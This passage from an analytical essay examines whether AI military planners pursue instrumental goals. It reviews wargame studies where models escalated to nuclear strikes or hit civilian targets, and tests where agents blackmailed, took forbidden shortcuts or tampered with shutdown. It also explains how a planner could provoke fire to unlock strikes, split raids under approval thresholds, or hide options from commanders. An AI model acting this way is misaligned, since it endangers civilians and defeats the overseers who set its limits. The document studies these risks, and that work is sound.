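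Whether a written instruction restrains a planner depends mostly on the planner, while human approval also depends on the officer. Military orders to people are only words too, but soldiers have training and consciences, and they can face a court martial if they disobey.

### What a limit is worth to the planner

Suppose the harbour planner may strike only a certain number of batteries. Ignoring the risk of a wider war, the earlier calculation, in which the mission has a 54.7 percent chance of success with all ten batteries intact, gives these results:

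| Batteries it may strike | Chance of success | Gain from permission for one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7% | 3.4 points |
| 3 | 65.6% | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 74.0% | 4.6 points |
| 7 | 83.5% | 5.2 points |
| 9 | 94.2% | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

Economists call the last column the shadow price of a constraint (here meaning any limit, not only something the commander must do). It is how much the best achievable score improves when the limit is loosened by one unit, and so the most that a maximiser would give up to have it loosened. The shadow price of most limits falls as they loosen, since a tenth truck is usually worth less than a first. Here it rises, because destroying the last batteries is again worth more than destroying the first. A commander who grants a few strikes as a compromise therefore makes the next permission more valuable to the planner.

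The gain from relaxing a limit affects the planner's behaviour only if some plan can change that limit. Suppose the rules of engagement allow a strike on a battery once it has fired on a ship. The planner could route a supply ship close to the battery to draw its fire. If this lowers the chance of success by 2 percentage points and permission to strike raises it by 3.4, the plan that endangers the ship scores higher. The possibility of an order to stop creates a similar incentive, in this case to prevent the decision to give the order.

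A planner could also get around a numerical limit by splitting one attack into smaller ones. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research by Gregory McNeal on American practice in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the defence secretary or the president. Under such a rule, a raid on two batteries in one town that was expected to kill 40 civilians would need that approval, but two raids expected to kill 20 each might not, even though the expected death toll would be the same.

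A planner that only has to reach a set chance of success has less reason to do any of this. If the standard is 70 percent and the planner may strike five batteries, it already has a 74 percent chance, so permission to strike a sixth would not help it meet the standard. The staff could also make the planner's forecasts assume that the rules never change. The planner would then count the 2 points lost by endangering the supply ship but not the gain from a change in the rules, though it would also be unprepared if the government did change them.

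The shadow price can also help the government. Ministers who know that the tenth battery is worth 5.8 points of success can weigh that against the added risk of a wider war, and refuse.

### A planner that only advises

According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, American joint planning at the strategic level gives the president and the defence secretary "options and advice". A planner confined to that role can still influence the decision by leaving options out.

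Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each battery the planner destroys adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a wider war. The government considers a wider war ten times as bad as success is good. The planner ranks plans only by their chance of success and shows the commander the top three.

| Plan | Chance of success | Risk of a wider war | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy ten batteries | 90.0% | 10% | −10.0 |
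| Destroy nine | 85.7% | 9% | −4.3 |
| Destroy eight | 81.6% | 8% | 1.6 |
| *Not shown:* destroy none | 54.7% | 0% | 54.7 |

A careful commander picks the most restrained plan on the list and destroys eight batteries. He chooses freely and his figures are accurate, but the result is worth 1.6 to his government instead of 54.7. Approving each plan separately would not reveal the problem, because the plan he needed was not on the list.

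Military doctrine has a remedy for a planner that offers only strikes. NATO staffs should test whether each plan is feasible, acceptable, complete, suited to the mission and different enough from the others before it reaches the commander. Three plans for the same raid that differ only in size would probably fail the last test. To be acceptable, a plan must be worth the likely casualties, collateral effects and harm to society, among other things. The American manual *Joint Planning* likewise requires several feasible options and a statement of the operational and strategic risks. If one officer adds a plan without strikes, and the briefing shows the risk of a wider war, the commander can recover everything lost by having only strikes to choose from.

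A rival plan helps much less if the staff compare plans only by the planner's score. The officer's plan would then rank last, at 54.7 percent against 90. NATO staffs compare plans against criteria that the commander sets, so the commander can prevent this by including the risk of a wider war among the criteria.

### Whether human reviewers catch the problem

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how people respond to machine advice in a military task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age, who had also attended university. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually saw advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

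Cadets changed their answers slightly more than half as often as the public. They did so in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The adviser's testing status made almost no difference to the public. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that their training may explain this.

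The cadets may also just have been better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, they were right 77 percent of the time, while the public were right 52 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. Someone who knows the answer has less reason to change it. The surveys also date from different years, 2022 for the public and 2025 for the cadets. In addition, cadets are not yet officers.

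Reviewing a war plan differs from the task in the experiment, where people judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile and formed their own view before seeing the advice. The commander choosing among three raids starts from the machine's list. Its figures are all correct, so he will notice the problem only if he asks what the ranking left out. The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence that trained people can resist a wrong answer, but it provides little evidence about whether they would notice a missing option.

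A planner with a good record may be harder to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors from over-relying on a machine when it is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Too little trust can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system on the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

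The better argument for human review is that a headquarters has several reviewers, and a narrow ranking of plans would have to get past all of them. Staff from different specialities examine each plan. Where time permits, they also wargame it against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses, which could reveal that a raid would lead the neighbour to mine the channel. The finished plan has to comply with international humanitarian law, so legal advisers have grounds to object if it doesn't. The commander can change a plan, merge two or order a new one.

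NATO's doctrine describes what staffs should do and gives no figures on how often they catch a bad plan. It also lets a commander tell the staff to develop only one plan when time is short, which leaves no alternatives to compare. NATO wants commanders to deal quickly with any steps or feedback loops that slow planning down. Automation may also leave fewer people to object. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven targeting software needed 20 people to match a cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Most of those staff were probably not there to question targets, but some of them could have done so.

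### Limits in words: Drinkall's benchmark

Drinkall built a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, to measure which targets language models choose in a simulated war. In each simulation, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns, starting after one country launched a surprise attack on another. Each country could take up to three actions per turn, not counting messages, from a list of 30. The list ranged from peace talks to 15 kinds of strike: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

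| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Turns with a civilian strike, turns 1–4 | Turns with a civilian strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | two-thirds | 17.43 | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | one-sixth | 14.77 | 0.0% | 12.7% |

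Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were less than 2 percent of the maximum. But a ban on bombing hospitals has to hold every time, and even at a small failure rate, violations accumulate over a long campaign. A short test could also miss the problem, because the strikes became more common over time. A buyer who watched only the first four turns of each Gemini simulation would have seen none.

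Drinkall warns that the design probably influenced the results, since half the available actions were strikes. The study had no human comparison group, and newer models had replaced all three models tested by late 2026. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a current military system would choose to strike a hospital. They support the narrower conclusion that different models can carry different risks in the same situation, though the differences between models were not statistically significant for dual-use strikes.

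The benchmark also did not compare runs with and without an explicit ban on civilian targets, so it can't show how well models obey one. The list described the hospital strike as ending emergency care for the area, so a model that chose it had been told what the strike would do. The results show that a commander should put a ban on civilian targets in writing rather than trust the model's general knowledge of the law of war.

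A written ban may not be enough either. In *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (Carnegie Council, 2024), AI researcher Max Lamparth argues that no existing training method could reliably build in a precise rule such as "Never harm unarmed combatants". Lamparth also describes a wargame in which one model, told to avoid friendly casualties, became more likely to open fire on the enemy and turned a standoff into a battle. This suggests that an instruction to protect one group can make a plan more dangerous for another. The article is an opinion piece about models from 2024 or earlier, and better training may have reduced the problem since.

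Removing purely civilian targets from a planner's options is simpler than instructing it not to strike them. If Drinkall had removed the five civilian strikes from the list, no model could have chosen one. This would not work for dual-use targets, because the law sometimes allows attacks on them. A power station is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, but even then the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. Someone has to judge this case by case. If a legal adviser takes the estimate of military advantage from a planner that counts only open days, the legal judgment will depend partly on the planner's narrow objective.

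## Do present AI systems behave as the argument assumes?

The harbour planner pursues only its score because the example defines it that way. By contrast, the language models that armed forces are now trying out for planning first learn to continue human writing. Developers then train them further on people's judgements of their answers and on tasks that a program can check. Such a model may recommend an attack because the attack serves the aim, as the argument from instrumental convergence assumes. It may also be imitating what it has read about war, following a hint in its instructions, or making a mistake.

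### How to tell a means from a habit

A researcher can tell these apart by changing the aim or its deadline, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the model still pursues the subgoal. Suppose a planner bombs the batteries when its task is to keep the harbour open for 60 days. The researcher then gives it the same map, forces and neighbour, but asks it only to get one hospital ship out tonight, before any aircraft could reach the mainland. A planner that bombs only as a means to its aim should now leave the batteries alone.

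| Why the model bombs | If bombing no longer serves the aim | If only the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| It serves the aim | It stops | It carries on |
| It imitates writing about war | It probably carries on | Depends on what the new wording resembles |
| The instructions hint at bombing | It carries on while the hint remains | It stops if the hint goes |
| Random error | About as often as before | About as often as before |

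A model can pass this test without being a maximiser. For example, a planner that bombs only when nothing else will keep the harbour open would pass, but a maximiser would also bomb to keep it open an extra hour. A pass therefore supports the agency premise, that the planner chooses plans by their predicted effect, but leaves the maximising premise open. Few studies run the full test. Most vary the model, the wording or the amount of randomness, but not the aim.

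### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy, had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender, through protests and conventional attacks, to all-out nuclear war.

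The stated objectives mostly concerned territory and what depended on it. In one scenario, whichever side held more ground at the end of turn 15 would win an entire mineral concession. In another, defeat would topple the leader's government. In a third, three allies were watching for signs of weakness.

Reports differ on whether the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games or only threatened to. The university's announcement opens with threats in 95 percent of scenarios, then quotes Payne as saying that 95 percent of games saw tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller strikes that stop short of all-out war. The two figures measure different things but happen to be equal. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 20. The only game in which neither side crossed it was one that GPT-5.2 played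 against itself for 40 turns. However, the threshold covers every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the higher actions are threats against cities. A game could therefore count as nuclear use without a weapon going off, so the true number may be slightly lower than 20. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that the game's random accidents escalated to all-out war.

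Payne's comparison of games with and without a deadline comes closest to testing whether present AI systems behave as the argument assumes. The action scores below use the game's own scale, which the models did not see. A full conventional assault scores 80, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, with deadline | Wins over other models, no deadline | Wins over other models, with deadline |
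|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 appeared to use force when it became necessary. On the last turn of one game over the minerals, it wrote that it was behind, would have no later turn in which to recover, and would certainly be defeated unless it used nuclear weapons. It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. The scenario's description doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the model was probably not just following a hint.

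The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the games with deadlines also used different crises from the games without them. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required nuclear action, so a model that escalated there could have been doing roughly what its briefing recommended. The pattern also appeared in only one of the three models. The other two used about the same average level of force with and without a deadline.

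A deadline had the opposite effect in the harbour calculation, where a shorter mission made a strike less attractive because the batteries had less time to do harm. The harbour was already open and the planner only had to keep it open, whereas GPT-5.2 was losing and needed the situation to change before time ran out. A deadline gives a planner reason to wait if it is ahead and to gamble if it is behind. If the harbour were closed on day 59 and success required it to be open on day 60, the harbour planner would have the same incentive to gamble as GPT-5.2.

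King's College London also reports that no model ever chose any of the eight options for accommodation or surrender, some of them purely symbolic, even when it was losing badly. The mildest thing the models did was return to their starting positions, in about 7 percent of their choices. The rules of the game may explain part of this apparently strong bias towards force. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two actions, so a concession lost ground and brought nothing in return. In a real crisis, the harbour commander could offer to withdraw his aircraft in exchange for a ceasefire, and a good planner would value that trade. The games offered no such trade, so they don't show whether these models would have turned down a useful truce.

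### Other crises, other results

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that the King's results offer limited insight into real escalation because the scenarios were so abstract. He simulates wars over Taiwan and elsewhere, running each scenario hundreds of times. The first side to use nuclear weapons tends to do so when it is about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its state is in danger of collapse. The strikes usually stay limited, and most wars end in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

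Both Keay and Payne found that nuclear use became more likely as defeat approached, which fits the idea that the models treat it as a means to an end. But Keay requires his model to weigh escalation against restraint, which may explain some of its moderation. He also gives it a collection of military doctrine and past cases. The model may be copying the pattern from those cases, since writers on strategy have long expected the losing side to use nuclear weapons first. Imitation and calculation would then produce the same behaviour, and only giving the model a different aim could show which was responsible.

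Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of students at American universities. They gave the models the same briefings and lists of actions that the students had received in four exercises, on the Middle East, the Arctic, a crisis over Taiwan and an American wildfire. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases. In the second round, which the wildfire exercise lacked, agreement fell to 16 to 33 percent.

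The students and all six models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation over time is not unique to machines, and it may have been a reasonable response to how the crises developed. But the models explained their choices mostly in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk. If a model can describe increasingly severe actions in these terms, its explanations are weak evidence of what produced its choices. This also applies to GPT-5.2's explanation of its nuclear strike, even though that explanation closely matches the argument.

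### Escalation as imitation or noise

Models in earlier games showed less sign of pursuing an aim. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues that started much of this research. In each simulation, one model played eight nations for 14 days. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and all were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so their escalation rates no longer matter much.

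Escalation followed whether the games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis at all. A nation that escalates without a crisis may be pursuing some aim in its background story, but its choice does not seem to depend much on whether there is a threat to remove. The most violent model was GPT-4-Base, the only one that was trained to continue text but not then trained on human feedback. Such a model is the closest to pure imitation, so when given a story about eight rival nations, it may simply continue the story by having them fight.

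A study by Jensen and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter also summarise, suggests the same. It gave seven models 400 geopolitical scenarios and told each model which country it represented. The models acted most aggressively when representing the United States or the United Kingdom. This could reflect differences in countries' interests, but it could just as easily reflect how the models' training text described those two countries.

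Elbaum and Panter then tried to reduce escalation in the game. They used Rivera's peaceful starting scenario and a small model, Mistral-7B, whose developers had done little to train it against harmful answers. They ran the game ten times under each condition and scored the actions from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Condition | Average escalation score per nation |
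|---|---|
| Original instructions, high randomness | 6.37 |
| Medium randomness | 3.96 |
| Very low randomness | 3.33 |
| High randomness, asked to balance objectives against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 |
| High randomness, asked to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 |

"Randomness" here means the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely next word. Lowering the temperature cut escalation by almost half, even though the nations' objectives and situation stayed the same. If the model had been using force as the best means to its aims, less randomness should have made it use force more consistently. Much of the original escalation was therefore probably noise. Nuclear attacks were rare, at 0.08 per nation in each run, or about six across all ten runs.

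The de-escalation prompt, which added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800, cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. For an officer who already uses such a model, this is an easy and useful precaution. Elbaum and Panter go further and argue that proposals to restrict these models in national security are premature.

That conclusion is undercut by a limitation the paper acknowledges, which is that the game had no way to measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A planner that let the neighbour close the harbour on the first day would get an excellent escalation score, and so would one that kept it open with escorts and night repairs. The commander needs to know which of these the prompt produces, and the experiment doesn't show that. It also can't show whether the model had been using force as a means in the first place, because nobody recorded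 whether force worked. The results do show that a few words of instruction can easily outweigh whatever reason this small model had for escalating, which doesn't fit the picture of a determined maximiser.

### Direct tests of instrumental goals

Other researchers have tested for instrumental goals outside a military setting. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, tests whether language models behave like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Its 76 tasks invite a model to evade shutdown, hack into computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to be well-behaved or deceive people. A second model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning.

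In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. In the last stage, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could verify, such as solutions to maths problems. If rewarding success makes a system more inclined towards instrumental goals, the rate should have risen during this stage.

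| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on verifiable rewards | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose at first and then fell well below its starting level. In a larger version of the model, it also fell, from 35.5 percent after the first stage to 22.4 percent at the end. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for small, self-contained problems may narrow a model's behaviour instead of creating an open-ended pressure towards power. That narrowing would not carry over to a planner whose developers rewarded it for winning long simulated campaigns against an opponent.

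The measurements are unreliable. When a different model judged the same answers, the two judges agreed on 55 percent of them at the peak, compared with about half expected by chance. They agreed on 88 percent for the final model, but a judge that always answered "no" would have matched the first judge just as often. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that instrumental reasoning in an answer doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

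Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment, by Lynch and colleagues, examined how models act. The researchers gave models from several companies a job in a fictional firm, with access to information and freedom to act, and then put obstacles in the way of their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which uses passages from Anthropic's account, includes the main finding that models from every major developer tested were willing to do at least some harm. They resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could have killed someone. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

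Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reads tests like this one as support for instrumental convergence. He argues that AI agents resist deactivation because they pursue goals, have tools and understand their situation, and that there is no need to assume a survival instinct. This explanation is coherent, but there are others. The scenario, a fictional firm with a convenient secret about an executive, resembles a thriller, and a model trained on many thrillers may resort to blackmail because characters in them often do. A model may also identify the scenario as a likely test and behave differently as a result.

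*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper about prompting models to reason more carefully on ethical questions, reran the study's blackmail and espionage scenarios and found almost no misbehaviour. Every model refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or ran out of space while apparently on the way to refusing. Newer models may be safer, but Anthropic had published the scenarios, so developers could have trained against them and the models could have recognised them. The paper says that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

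### Blocking the permitted route

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed the experiment in *Instrumental Choices* to avoid most of these problems. They note that earlier studies found high rates of sabotage when a model faced shutdown during simple maths tasks, and that later analysis traced much of this to ambiguous instructions. Their own tasks are ordinary office jobs on a computer, with low stakes and written rules. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. It can request an extension or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it has to finish an analysis before its machine shuts down, and could tamper with the shutdown controls. These are small-scale cases of acquiring resources and staying in operation. The harbour planner would face a choice like the first if it wanted another command's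 drones.

Ten models attempted seven tasks, each in eight versions that differed from one another in a single respect, such as whether anyone was watching, how clear the rules were or how much depended on success. Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked what the model had done, so the results don't depend on the model's own explanations or on another model's assessment.

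The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. The rate rose far more than with any other change when the researchers blocked the permitted route, so that only the forbidden shortcut could complete the task. It was then 15.7 percentage points higher than in the basic version (33 more of 210 runs). The rules and the task were the same, and only the usefulness of the shortcut had changed. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that present AI agents sometimes break a rule because doing so serves their task.

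It is also evidence against the maximising premise. A maximiser that cared only about the task would have taken the shortcut every time it was the only way to finish. Even if all 86 cases had come from the basic and blocked versions, the agents could have taken the shortcut in at most 59 of the 210 blocked runs, or 28 percent. In some of the other runs they may have failed to find it, but that probably doesn't explain most of them, because the tasks put the shortcut within easy reach.

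Telling the agents that success was critical did not have a comparable effect. A pure maximiser would not have responded either, since calling a task important doesn't change which actions complete it. An agent that weighs its task against the rules might have responded, but perhaps these agents gave the rules too much weight for the statement to matter, or took it for the usual workplace exaggeration.

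An average over ten models also hides large differences between models and between tasks. Two Gemini models account for about two-thirds of the cases, and three of the seven tasks account for 85 percent. An armed force choosing a planner would therefore learn more from testing a specific model on the intended job than from any general claim about AI. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that a model that breaks an instruction in order to finish a task is not necessarily planning strategically against people's interests.

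### Do language models supply the missing limits?

A language model might still be safe with an incomplete objective if it understood what its users had left out. Thorstad uses this possibility against the argument for catastrophe. In a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent machine asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the same single aim, and it listed sensible research strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and gave the right moral reasons.

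He credits the general point to the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language models understand morality well and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. On this view, the omission premise is much weaker. A commander who asks for 60 days of open harbour doesn't have to mention the villages near the batteries, because the model will infer that he would not want them destroyed.

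Some of the evidence supports this. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 tended to confine its nuclear strikes to military targets and avoid population centres, even though its briefings did not tell it to. The office agents' behaviour is weaker evidence, because the rules they mostly followed were usually written down.

But GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons despite the same restraint, and Gemini threatened to destroy the other side's cities. Drinkall's models sometimes struck civilian targets. A model can call an act wrong when asked and still carry it out in the tenth turn of a long game. Thorstad's question to GPT-4o was also easy because it named the atrocity and asked for an opinion, while a staff officer reviewing a plan would have to think to ask about it.

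War adds a further difficulty because many of a commander's unstated limits are matters of degree, unlike the obvious limits in Russell's story. Nearly everyone agrees that a planner shouldn't infect the human race with cancer, but governments disagree about whether to accept a 3 percent risk of a wider war to keep a port open. A model can't infer its own government's position from general moral knowledge. In the comparison by Solopova and colleagues, even the best models matched the students' choices only a third of the time by the second round. The students were not commanders and may not have agreed among themselves, so a model that differed from them wasn't necessarily wrong. Still, if a model often chooses differently from the people it replaces, a commander can't safely leave it to guess how much risk he would accept.

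Present models apply some unstated limits, especially when the harm is flagrant and someone points it out, but they do so unevenly. Thorstad's reply is therefore more convincing against the extreme claim it was meant to answer than against the military claim.
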